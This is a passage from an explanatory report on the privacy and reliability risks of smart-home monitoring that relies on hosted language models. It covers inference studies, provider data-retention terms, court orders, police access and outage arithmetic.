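In 2024, another group of researchers tested what someone without that skill could do. They imagined an attacker who obtains a home's readings, perhaps from a data leak, and wants to plan a burglary or stalk the resident. The attacker can write prompts by trial and error but can't program and knows nothing about machine learning.

The researchers took readings from two apartments in CASAS, a public collection of sensor recordings from homes. They removed the sensors that cover less than a metre, because ordinary households rarely own them. That left one apartment with four motion sensors, four thermometers and a door sensor, and the other with a somewhat larger set that included lights. They uploaded the files to OpenAI's chat interface and asked plain questions, repeating each experiment about ten times.

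In the first experiment, GPT-4 had to reconstruct one Monday in August, and it got 14 of the 24 hours right. It did well on the morning hours, but then reported a lunch and a dinner although no kitchen sensor had fired at those times. It also missed that the resident had gone out, which was the most important fact in the file for a burglar.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the resident's routine over a week, and it failed almost completely. It produced time slots such as "12:00–12:00", covered only parts of the day, or reported "no significant activity". The researchers obtained one usable timetable, which listed ten activities for each of seven days. Only 11 of the 70 entries were correct, and the bedtime was wrong every day.

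GPT-4 did better at detecting unusual events in one apartment. It found both that occurred in a week of readings: a door that stood open for more than an hour and an office light that stayed on for more than ten hours. In the other apartment, it reported only events that hadn't happened.

In November the researchers repeated the first experiment with the newer GPT-4o, which did much worse. Its timelines had gaps, some activities lasted a minute, and many labels were "Unknown" or "Various". The researchers then tried a longer, more structured prompt and supplied weeks of labelled data from the same apartment, including the labels for the day in question. Both models still did worse than GPT-4 had done with the simple prompt, and most of GPT-4o's timelines were unrelated to the readings. In the sixth experiment, the researchers gave the models no readings to see what they would write.

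The researchers concluded that easy access to language models does not in itself create a privacy risk. That is fair for an unskilled attacker in 2024, but it does not apply to a provider, which employs engineers, can convert readings to sentences as ADL-LLM does, and may hold years of data rather than a week. The researchers also suspect that the chat interface cut off part of their long inputs without telling them. If so, file handling caused some of the failures.

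Newer papers do not necessarily test newer models. *Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction* (Doctorarastoo, Flanigan and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-4o-mini, and Radway and colleagues used Llama 3.2 and 3.3. The failures of 2024 therefore do not establish a limit on what a current model could do with the same file. The readings can support better answers. In Aruba, also a CASAS home, a small classifier that Shi and colleagues trained for comparison labelled 89% of the time correctly without any language model.

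### Guesses that need no data

The sixth experiment casts doubt on the successes as well as the failures. When GPT-4 and GPT-4o were told to continue without any dataset, they still described plausible days, with sleep, breakfast, work and an evening on the sofa. They also wrote realistic days for a baker, a student or a shift worker when asked.

A model may answer correctly from its general knowledge of how people live rather than from the readings. Someone who had never seen the file could have guessed most of GPT-4's 14 correct hours, which included six of sleep after midnight, an hour each for waking up, getting ready and breakfast, and three of relaxation in the evening.

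Doctorarastoo and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict the next activity of the resident in the Aruba dataset without sensor readings. They gave it the day and time, the last three activities and their durations, a short description of the household and an outline of the rooms. It was right 49% of the time with no examples and 53% with two. The three previous activities came from labels in the dataset, so the predictions were not pure guesswork. Even so, an accuracy of 50% from a model that does receive readings would be hard to interpret until someone had measured how much the readings added.

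A language model's general knowledge also produces systematic errors. The resident of Home B often ate in the living room, and ADL-LLM tended to label this as relaxing on the couch. Civitarese and colleagues suspect that the model relied on what most people do in living rooms, whereas a classifier trained on this resident's data had learned the resident's own habits. Such a model is likely to be least accurate for people with unusual routines, such as night workers or someone who sleeps in an armchair because of a bad back.

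A provider learns something from Ruth's sensors when she departs from the average, but not when it correctly guesses that she sleeps at night. A good test of the privacy risk would therefore run the same prompt with and without the readings and count only the difference, preferably on days when the resident did something out of character. By that standard, GPT-4's discovery of the open door is better evidence of a privacy risk than its correct answers for the nine hours up to the end of breakfast.

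### Health, religion and relationships

Radway and colleagues asked models for sensitive facts about people, not just their activities. They built an app called PRIVA-SEE and recruited 465 adults in the United States, who gave it access to their contacts, calendar, current location and photos, and on iPhones their reminders. The app chose ten photos, preferring screenshots, favourites and photos in folders with names like "private" or "secret". Llama models on a university cluster then looked for facts about each person's health, politics, relationships and habits, and the system kept the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true. On average this took less than three minutes.

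Participants rated 48.8% of the deductions about them as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. About a quarter of the deductions concerned location, 17% money, 11% relationships, 8.5% medical conditions, 4.5% religion and 2.6% mental health. One accurate deduction was that a user had ADHD and took Concerta for it. The model identified a probable member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints from organisation names in an address book, and a possible pregnancy from a calendar entry for an ultrasound.

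The same confound applies here, because some deductions were so general that they would fit a large part of the population, such as one about a suburban homeowner on a moderate to high income. Radway and colleagues compare the deductions' accuracy with an earlier finding that data brokers were right 24.4% of the time about gender and age group, but that was a different task. A stricter comparison would have been with a model's guesses from the participant's postcode alone. The postcode could not explain the ADHD deduction, because a model cannot infer a brand of medication from it.

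Phones are more revealing than homes in some ways, partly because people write in them. The word "ultrasound" in a calendar is almost a direct statement of what the person is doing, and no motion sensor produces anything like it. A provider that receives only door contact and motion data may not be able to tell which church a household's residents attend.

In other respects, home sensors reveal more than phones do. PRIVA-SEE used ten photos and one location from a single moment, whereas home sensors record continuously, including at night and when the phone is charging in another room. They also record everyone who comes in, while a phone usually has one owner who can refuse permission. Even on phones, almost a quarter of the deductions were about "you or someone close to you", so they already extended to participants' families, who had not joined the study.

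The comparison is closest for homes with cameras or a voice assistant, because these collect images and words, as PRIVA-SEE's models used. With motion sensors, a model must also infer facts about the person from patterns of movement. Civitarese and colleagues note that difficulty with daily activities is one of the main signs clinicians use to assess cognitive decline, and they are collecting sensor data from the homes of people with mild cognitive impairment in the hope of recognising its onset. They have not yet shown that a language model can do this. If one can, anyone with access to a server that stores such readings could make the same deduction.

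### Do errors protect residents?

Participants called nearly a third of PRIVA-SEE's deductions somewhat or extremely inaccurate, and ADL-LLM often confuses one meal with another. A company relying on deductions this unreliable might seem to know too little about its customers to do much harm.

This is a reasonable view of one night's data, but a provider may have hundreds of nights. *Knowledge Graph-Guided Temporal Behavior Interpretation with a Local LLM Agent* assumes that single events, or even whole days, are not enough to understand a change in behaviour. *SensorPersona* (2026) draws lasting profiles of people from long records of their phone sensor data, without images.

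TRACE shows that a long record of a resident's routine can help identify activities from sensor data. Shi and colleagues used earlier recordings to describe the resident's habits and the usual times and places of activities. A trained classifier labels new readings, and a language model checks the labels against this description. In Milan, a CASAS home where activities are hard to tell apart, TRACE labelled 54% of the time correctly over test periods of 20 days, compared with 16% for the best of three classifiers without this help. In Aruba, where the classifiers already did well, TRACE did no better (86% against 89%). Because these percentages measure time, they give more weight to long activities such as sleep. By macro F1, which weights every activity equally, TRACE scored only 0.29 in Milan.

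Using a resident's routine to interpret sensor data has a drawback for somebody like Ruth. TRACE treats short, isolated events as probable noise and discourages labels that don't fit the resident's habits unless the evidence is strong. That suits a company that wants to know when a customer usually goes to bed. But a monitoring service built this way might ignore two minutes in the hall at 2 a.m. and record a night of unbroken sleep.

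Counting is a simpler way to use a long record. Suppose Ruth normally gets up once a night to use the bathroom. The system misses one visit in five, and on average it also reports 0.3 visits a night that never happened, so it will report about 1.1 a night (0.8 real and 0.3 false). If she develops a urinary infection and gets up three times a night, the system will report about 2.7 visits, of which 2.4 are real.

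One night's count can't prove that Ruth is ill. If the counts vary randomly around their average, following a Poisson distribution, the system will report three or more visits on about one ordinary night in ten. Over a week, it should report about 8 visits when Ruth is well and about 19 when she is ill. Chance would produce 19 or more in fewer than one healthy week in 2,000. The weekly total therefore makes the change in Ruth's nights clear, even though the system is wrong about individual visits as often as before.

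However, more data corrects only some kinds of error. A month of readings can establish that somebody uses the bathroom three times a night, but not why. The cause could be an infection, diabetes, a new water tablet, a hot week in which the resident drank more, or a visiting daughter using the same bathroom. If the provider's software infers diabetes, another month of the same readings will make the count more certain, but not the diagnosis.

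Wrong deductions can hurt people too. A false "probable diabetes" could leave Ruth wrongly uninsurable, a harm the Open Home Foundation worries about, and a family wrongly told that a relative is "increasingly confused at night" may start looking at care homes. PRIVA-SEE's participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate deductions about them but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant, whose income the model had overestimated, worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might reach the same conclusion, though some others liked being thought rich.

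A language model can also make a mistake more convincing. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* reports two surveys with more than 200 people, in which users preferred explanations written by language models to those produced by fixed rules. The researchers consider over-reliance the main risk, and give examples in which the model gave an intuitive explanation for a wrong label. If Ruth has gone out into the street but her daughter reads that she "got up to use the bathroom, as she often does at this hour", her daughter will probably go back to sleep.

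## What happens to the data once a provider holds it

By a quarter past two, the model has answered "leaving home" and the hub has called Ruth's daughter. Nobody needs the paragraph about Ruth any more, but the provider normally keeps a copy. How long it keeps the copy and who may read it depend mainly on the type of account that sent the request. Ruth's daughter has probably never had a reason to ask which type that is.

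### The copy that stays behind

Suppose the monitoring service buys its model from OpenAI. OpenAI's developer terms describe two kinds of stored data. Application state is whatever a feature must save to work, such as a conversation the customer wants to continue later. Abuse-monitoring logs can hold prompts, replies and the output of automatic classifiers, and OpenAI uses them to find customers who break its rules. By default, OpenAI logs all API use and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Home Assistant's default setting against storing requests applies only to application state, so a household that relies on it may still have up to a month of requests in the abuse logs.

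The rules also vary with the type of request. OpenAI keeps nothing from audio that a developer sends only for transcription, but it logs the transcript if the developer then sends it to a chat model. It also logs text that it turns into embeddings. Dhekane and Ploetz's method would therefore lose much of its privacy advantage if OpenAI ran the sentence encoder.

Ruth's service sends a two-minute window 720 times a day, so with thirty-day retention the log could hold about 21,600 descriptions of her at any time. In the earlier example, one week of bathroom visits was enough to reveal the change in Ruth's nights, and the log covers four weeks. OpenAI has no obvious reason to count the visits, but somebody who obtained the log could.

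Staff read very little of this text. Usually, as Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes for the Gemini API, software scans the traffic and authorised employees may look at what it flags. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) that, for its most capable models, no employee can read stored conversations by default, only a small set of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

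Subcontractors handle the data too. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses. If the model calls an outside tool, the company behind that tool applies its own retention policy to the data it receives.

### Consumer, developer and zero-retention terms

Consumer accounts usually have the loosest terms. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, Google saves what people ask a Gemini speaker if they have set up Voice Match, which recognises their voices, and left the Home History setting on. It keeps this activity for 18 months by default, and also uses it to train generative AI models while Home History is on. Owners can switch the setting off or choose to keep activity for 3 or 36 months. These controls don't cover manual adjustments to Nest thermostats, cameras and locks. Google keeps a separate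 record of those, which owners can't see in their activity history, and deletes it when they delete the account.

A different document, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), covers people who control their lights from the Gemini app on a phone. It lists the names of smart home devices among the data Google collects, and says that human reviewers read a subset of chats. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, but a chat that begins with somebody's name, age and diagnosis can still identify that person.

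When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?*. If the user has allowed training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. OpenAI also promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days and has a setting that controls whether chats are used for training, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

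Developers who use a model through an API key get better terms. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic trains on it only with express permission. Anthropic promises to delete API prompts and replies within 30 days, with exceptions (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). Google keeps Gemini API prompts and replies for 55 days.

Zero data retention is a contract under which the provider doesn't store prompts or replies once it has answered. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to be approved for it, and Anthropic offers it to "some enterprise API customers". It doesn't cover certain features. For example, a company might send the windows as a batch to get an overnight summary of Ruth's day, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that batches are stored for 29 days and do not qualify.

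The main terms in late 2026 were these:

| Company | Consumer account | Ordinary developer access | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deleted chats go within 30 days; a setting controls training | Up to 30 days; no training by default | By approval; some features and models excluded |
| Anthropic | Deleted chats go within 30 days; up to 5 years if the user allows training | Within 30 days; no training without permission | By approval; strongest models need a newer arrangement |
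| Google | Gemini speakers: 18 months by default, with training | Paid Gemini API: 55 days, no training | On Google Cloud, depends on the contract and model |
| Amazon | Alexa: recordings deleted after 3 or 18 months if the owner chooses, or never saved | Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service: Amazon handles the data under its own terms | Anthropic's strongest models still need 30 days' storage, inside Amazon's cloud |

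A small device maker normally gets the terms in the middle column, as does a hobbyist who uses Home Assistant and pays by credit card. A large monitoring company may be able to negotiate zero retention, but it has to ask, and a family can't tell from the sensor whether the company did.

The hobbyist is also easier for OpenAI to identify, because their account has their name and card number. Ruth's requests reach OpenAI under the device maker's account, so OpenAI knows who she is only if the prompt identifies her, and the maker could remove her name.

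Free access can be much less private. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed human reviewers to read and annotate prompts sent on the free quota, and allowed Google to use those prompts to develop its products. Google told developers not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information this way, and almost any description of a person's movements around a bedroom is personal information. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get the paid terms even when they pay nothing, and a later version of the terms keeps this exception.

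### Logging for the strongest models

Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts to its most capable models, and the models' replies, for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. It does this to catch attacks that are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and a classifier that examines one request at a time will miss the pattern. This is a good argument for keeping a log, but it also shows why a log of Ruth's nights is sensitive, since many requests together can reveal patterns that a single request does not.

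Other companies have made similar changes. Google Cloud logs every prompt sent to outside models it designates "Advanced AI", unless the model's provider approves an exemption. These models include Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Sol. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also looked for ways to detect abuse without holding readable prompts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that can leave the data on infrastructure the customer controls and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic now lets eligible organisations keep sealed safety data in their own storage. These options are for companies with engineers and an account manager. A small monitoring firm can more simply use a less capable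 Anthropic model that the logging requirement doesn't cover, since telling sleeping from leaving home doesn't require the strongest model on the market.

### When the provider doesn't delete

Every retention period above has exceptions. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, even under a zero-retention contract. Its general policies allow it to keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. A daughter who pastes her mother's sensor log into Claude and clicks "thumbs down" on the answer has submitted feedback, which Anthropic keeps for five years. If Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, and deleting the original from the account does not delete that copy.

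OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any possible match for manual review, regardless of the customer's contract. Classifiers make mistakes, and one could easily flag an innocent image from a camera in a nursery or bathroom. A stranger would then look at the family's picture as part of OpenAI's normal review process.

Training is even harder to reverse. When a consumer turns off the setting that allows training on their chats, Anthropic stops using those chats for future training, but the data remains in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

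A court can also order a provider to keep data that it would otherwise delete, for almost all its users at once. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's output for copies of their articles. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve all of its logs. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. Wang (2025) was dissatisfied with its answers, and on 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

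According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. It would therefore have covered the records of a monitoring service on ordinary developer terms, even though neither the service nor its customers were involved in the newspaper's copyright case. OpenAI said that it stored the data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it.

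OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) attributes this to an agreement between the two sides, which Wang put into effect by order on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving output from certain accounts. In late October, OpenAI said it was holding a limited set of user data from April to September and would not hand it over "at this time". By November, the two sides were disputing the newspaper's demand for millions of private ChatGPT conversations.

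The five months of the order are the best evidence of how far a deletion promise can be relied on. OpenAI appears to have meant its promise, since it appealed the order, but it still had to keep data it had promised to delete. The only customers unaffected were those whose data it had never stored and those the court had excluded.

### Police requests

The best-known case of police seeking recordings from a home assistant began in November 2015, when Victor Collins died in a hot tub at his friend James Bates's house in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police charged Bates with murder and served Amazon with a warrant for recordings from his Echo. Amazon resisted, arguing that the First Amendment protects what people ask Alexa and what it answers, but handed over the recordings in March 2017 after Bates consented. Investigators also used readings from the house's smart water meter. The readings showed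 unusually heavy use in the middle of the night, and investigators suggested that somebody had hosed down the patio. Prosecutors dropped the charge later that year. The meter readings are more relevant than the Echo recordings to a home without microphones, because investigators used them in a murder case even though they showed only how much water was used and when.

How easily American police can get such data depends partly on the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), about bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about dialled telephone numbers, the Supreme Court held that people lose the Fourth Amendment's protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The government can then often get that information without a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause of a crime. Applied mechanically, the doctrine leaves Ruth with no constitutional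 protection for text held by a model provider. But "voluntarily" describes her situation badly, because her daughter signed the contract, the device maker chose the model, and Ruth may not know that a model is involved.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's mobile phone company without a warrant. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the suspect kept a reasonable expectation of privacy in those records and that the government generally needed a warrant to obtain them. The majority reasoned that such records are revealing and comprehensive, and that phones generate them automatically. It called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

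Sensor text has all of those features. It is continuous, nobody decides to create each entry, and it describes the inside of a home, where Fourth Amendment protection has traditionally been strongest. A government lawyer would answer that a mobile phone is practically indispensable and a hosted monitoring service isn't. That argument is fairly good when the user is a gadget enthusiast, but poor when the user's alternative is a care home. The case for requiring a warrant is also stronger for a month of Ruth's windows than for one typed question about a dark kitchen, because *Carpenter* was about the accumulation of records.

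A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to household readings two months later, in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*. The city's electricity utility had installed meters that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. Residents objected that the readings showed when they were at home and what they were doing. The Seventh Circuit agreed that collecting the data was a search. It also rejected the city's third-party argument, partly because residents who needed electricity had not made a real choice to share their data. The city still won because the court found the search reasonable, given that the utility collected the readings to run the grid and not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that shorter intervals, or easy access for the police, could change the result.

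Each window of Ruth's sensor data covers two minutes and has a label such as "using the bathroom", so *Naperville* supports treating the windows as private. But the case does not restrict a model provider's own conduct, because the Fourth Amendment binds the government. It applied in *Naperville* because the city owned the utility. A private company may collect whatever its customers' contracts and other laws allow, and the constitutional question arises only when an official asks for the data.

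Even if residents won completely on that question, police with a valid warrant could still get whatever data the company has. How long the company keeps the data may therefore protect Ruth more than the legal standard does. A provider that keeps logs for 30 days can be made to hand over last week's nighttime data, while one that stored nothing has no past data to produce, although a court could order it to start storing it.

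### Products for older people

People with especially sensitive data often get little information about where it goes. *Tech to Support Older Adults and Caregivers*, from the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports on a review of 50 products, ranging from fall detectors and location trackers to chatbots. Few of them gave clear information about how they use AI or whether sensitive data is used in machine learning. Some companies do not tell users when software is interpreting their voice, gestures or behaviour. The article doesn't say how many products failed on each point, so it is evidence that the problem is common but gives only a rough idea of how common.

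The forum makes two other observations that apply to Ruth. A caregiver often sets up the product and accepts its data practices on the older person's behalf. Most products are also designed for a fixed relationship between one caregiver and one older person, and offer few ways to give a neighbour, a nurse and a son different access or to change the arrangement later. The forum concludes that consent should not be the only protection. That seems right, since Ruth may have consented, if anyone asked her, when she understood the question better than she does now.

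Audio monitors can reveal sensitive information about a household. Home Instead, a home-care agency, publishes a list of what an audio monitor called Sensi detects in its clients' homes. The list includes falls and calls for help, as a family would expect, but also signs of cognitive decline, low mood, talk of self-harm, and "intense interactions" when a client resists care. Software has to process ordinary conversation, including conversation with visitors, to pick out remarks such as talk of self-harm.

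In June 2026 Wired reported on a monitor that had sent a father's private remarks to his caregivers. A hosted model's retention policy would not prevent that, because the caregivers would still have their copies even if the provider deleted its own immediately. Running the model in the house would not prevent it either if the software still forwarded such remarks.

Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, a talking companion robot for older adults, told Fortune (2026) that it encrypts users' information, separates out identifying details and will never sell customers' data. Users can ask the robot to forget something or ask the company to delete their data. These measures are sensible, but a family considering any such product should also ask whether the maker sends requests to another company's model, and on what terms, because a maker can only delete the copies it controls.

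### Exposure, misuse and breach

Supporters of hosting can point to the providers' security measures. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes strong encryption for stored data and data in transit, and an option for some customers to hold their own keys. OpenAI also says independent auditors validate its testing and monitoring. Its smart-home customers benefit from these measures without having to understand them.

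How much encryption and audits help depends on what a household fears. They mainly address breaches, in which somebody gets the data without permission. Misuse occurs when somebody with legitimate access uses the data for a purpose the household never accepted. Exposure occurs whenever people or companies outside the home can read the data in the normal course of business, even if nobody does anything wrong.

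No large leak of household sensor prompts from a model provider has become public so far. FindLaw's coverage of the Alexa changes said that no major breach of customer data directly under Amazon's control had been reported, and attributed most incidents at Amazon's cloud division to third-party users. In the closest recent case at a model provider, OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 that an intruder had taken information about API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The stolen data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts. API customers include hobbyists who use their own keys.

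This record deserves some weight, but less than a twenty-year record would. Few homes sent a continuous stream of sensor text to language models before about 2024, so there has been little to steal. A leak of a provider's general logs would also contain household data, but people might not describe it as a leak of household data.

The record on misuse is worse. Tech Newsday's *Amazon to Discontinue Local Voice Processing on Echo Devices Starting March 28* reports that in 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, criticised Amazon for giving tens of thousands of employees access to Alexa recordings, though many didn't need it. Such excessive access makes misuse easier. In a separate complaint that year against Ring, Amazon's camera company, the commission described an employee who had watched thousands of videos from women's cameras in places like bedrooms and bathrooms.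 Encryption would not have stopped this employee, whose account could open the files. Access controls like those Anthropic now describes might have, and a log that reviewers can't alter would at least have recorded the viewing.

Even if every employee behaves perfectly, a provider on ordinary terms still has a copy of Ruth's paragraph that a classifier can flag or a court can demand. Zero retention removes most of the stored copies, and attested hardware is meant to protect the text during inference as well. Ruth's daughter can't buy either protection directly, so she has to find a monitoring company that says it has done so and trust that claim.

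## What stops working when the hosted model fails, changes or is withdrawn

On Ruth's night, the hub had a connection, the model promptly returned the right label, and her daughter's phone rang. Even a monitoring company that protects data perfectly can't promise this every night, because the alert relies on computers that other companies run.

A household function depends on an outside service if it stops or changes when the service does. This can happen in four ways. In an outage, the service stops temporarily. In version drift, the service keeps running, but an updated model gives different answers. In a withdrawal, the provider stops offering a particular model, by choice or under orders, while staying in business. In a closure, the company behind a device shuts down, and the device may never work properly again.

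### Recent outages

On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS in northern Virginia disrupted services across the internet. Users sent the tracking site DownDetector over 11 million reports of problems at more than 2,500 companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and owners of Alexa speakers and Ring doorbells reported that their devices had stopped working. Pingoru's *Ring incident* (2025), which copies Ring's own status record, records a disruption of 12 hours and 26 minutes and classes it as "minor". The outage also affected Ring's support telephone line, according to IsDown's *Multiple System Outage* (2025).

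Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces all this to two copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of a database many other services use. One copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the database with no address. The automatic system couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers did it by hand. They found the source in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the event lasted fourteen and a half hours because other systems had built up backlogs they could not clear.

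Some homes took even longer to recover. On 14 November, Sonos' *Alexa AWS October 20 Outage* (2025) was still warning owners that the outage might have disconnected their speakers from Alexa, and explaining how to reconnect them. If Ruth had a disconnected Sonos speaker, she couldn't have used Alexa on it until somebody who could follow the instructions visited.

Eight Sleep sells mattress covers that heat or cool the person in bed and cost more than $2,000. Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage* reports that some covers kept heating during the outage and some beds got stuck in odd positions. The covers have buttons, but these worked only through a distant data centre, so pressing them did nothing without an internet connection. The failure didn't involve a language model, but it is a good warning for anyone designing a home around one.

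Voice assistants failed several times in the summer of 2026. On 30 June, some Google Home devices took up to a minute to reply or failed to answer, while Google's status pages showed nothing relevant (Schenck, 2026, *Google Home devices not listening to you today*). On 23 July, Alexa stopped connecting with Ring for some customers. *Amazon Alexa was down* (Younker, 2026) reported more than 2,000 complaints and one tester whose doorbell announcements arrived a minute late, by which time a caller may have left. On 17 August, Google Home devices began to ignore voice commands without giving an error, for nearly twelve hours in some cases. Schenck could still control the same devices through the phone app (Schenck, 2026, *Google Home devices should now be up and running again*).

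The outage that most directly involved language models was on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed for some users on the same morning. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the companies' explanations: a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure problem at Anthropic and an outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic's failure also affected its API, which a monitoring service would use. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) reports that most Claude models recovered before Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so a service that relied on either of those two would have recovered sooner if it could switch to another Claude model.

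### Causes and repair times

Microsoft's internal records give a better idea of ordinary failures than press reports, which cover the ones that millions of people notice. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 on a platform that runs language, vision and speech models for customers. About 60% began in the software that runs the model, most often when a request timed out or a server ran out of resources. Infrastructure problems such as faulty machines caused another 20%, wrong settings caused 16%, and operational problems such as badly configured alerts caused the last 4%.

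In April, a quarter of these incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and in May a quarter took more than about 49 hours. An incident may consist only of slow replies or occasional errors, so customers didn't necessarily lose service for that long. In almost half the cases engineers only monitored the problem, often because it was already passing. Automatic checks caught about 74% of the incidents, and people found the rest.

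*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI services are harder to maintain than other cloud services. At Microsoft, from June 2020 to February 2024, incidents involving generative AI took about 70% longer on average to bring under control than incidents in other services. People reported 38% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 14% of the others. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so both figures may well have improved since.

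Chen and colleagues also found that in 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the service returned a useless or wrong reply without reporting an error. No outage tracker would list these failures. A worn-out processor, for instance, can make a model produce gibberish. The category also includes content filters that block legitimate requests, which could happen here because the prompts regularly describe an old woman in her bathroom. Ruth's hub would record a normal connection and response time throughout.

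### How small failures add up

An alert about Ruth requires four things to work at once: the hub and its power supply, the broadband connection, the device maker's servers and the hosted model. Suppose the hub and the maker's servers each work 99.9% of the time, and the broadband and the model each work 99.5%. These round numbers are illustrative, but not pessimistic. A single Ring incident in October 2025 lasted longer than the 8.8 hours of downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year.

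If the four fail independently of each other, the chance that all of them are working is the product of the four figures:

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.995 ≈ 0.988

The alert is therefore unavailable about 1.2% of the time, or about 105 hours a year, although no single part is down for more than 44 hours. If Ruth walks out at night ten times in a year, there is about an 11% chance that the alert will be down for at least one of those walks.

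The same arithmetic applies to other designs. A local model doesn't need the maker's servers or the model provider, but its alert still has to leave the flat, so the broadband connection remains a weak point. A mobile connection can back up the broadband. The table assumes that the mobile connection also works 99.5% of the time and that the hub still works 99.9% of the time when it runs a model.

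| Design | Hours a year without alerts |
|---|---|
| Hosted model, broadband only | 105 |
| Two hosted models from different providers, broadband only | 61 |
| Two hosted models, broadband and mobile | 18 |
| Local model, broadband only | 53 |
| Local model, broadband and mobile | 9 |

On these assumptions, running the model in the flat without changing the broadband removes only half the family's downtime. Adding a mobile connection, which costs much less than a computer that can run a language model, removes most of the rest. If the family keeps the hosted model instead, adding a mobile connection prevents about as many hours of downtime as adding a second model provider would.

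### Whether a second provider helps

If two model providers each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or 13 minutes. One provider alone is down for almost 44 hours a year.

Microsoft's records give some support to the assumption of independence. Ranganathan and colleagues found that about 96% of the severe incidents affected a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach a model. A service that could have switched to another endpoint, even at the same company, would often have kept working. Ranganathan and colleagues report that Microsoft's engineers resolved only about 4.5% of the incidents by redirecting traffic, and they recommend automating this.

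The outages on the morning of 3 September 2026 are evidence that hosted models from different companies do not fail independently. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, measured from the start of OpenAI's fault to the end of Anthropic's. OpenAI says it fixed its routing error after 34 minutes and then had a separate period of errors, so 34 minutes is the safer figure for the overlap. Three independent services that each worked 99.5% of the time would all be down together for about four seconds a year, and would take roughly five centuries to accumulate 34 minutes of shared downtime.

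The comparison is exaggerated, because each outage affected only some users and because the press is less likely to cover outages at three companies when they happen on different days. The reports list ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex as OpenAI's affected products but don't mention its API, so a monitoring service that used Claude as its main model and OpenAI's API as its backup might have missed nothing that morning. No company has confirmed a common cause.

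Two providers can still fail from the same cause. SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" affected by the failure in Memphis, so other companies' work depended on the same building. Two model providers may rent servers from the same cloud host, and so may the device maker. When one chatbot goes down, its users may also switch to another and overload it. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from something that also stops the other, both are down together for about four and a half hours a year, compared with 13 minutes if their failures were independent. That is still far less than the 44 hours for one provider alone.

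A backup provider also has drawbacks that the arithmetic doesn't include. Whenever the service switches over, another company receives Ruth's paragraph and has its own rules on how long to keep it. Somebody also has to build the switch in advance and make sure the prompt works on both models. Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model to see whether the work continues. Few families could run this test themselves, but they could ask a monitoring company when it last ran one.

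### Version drift

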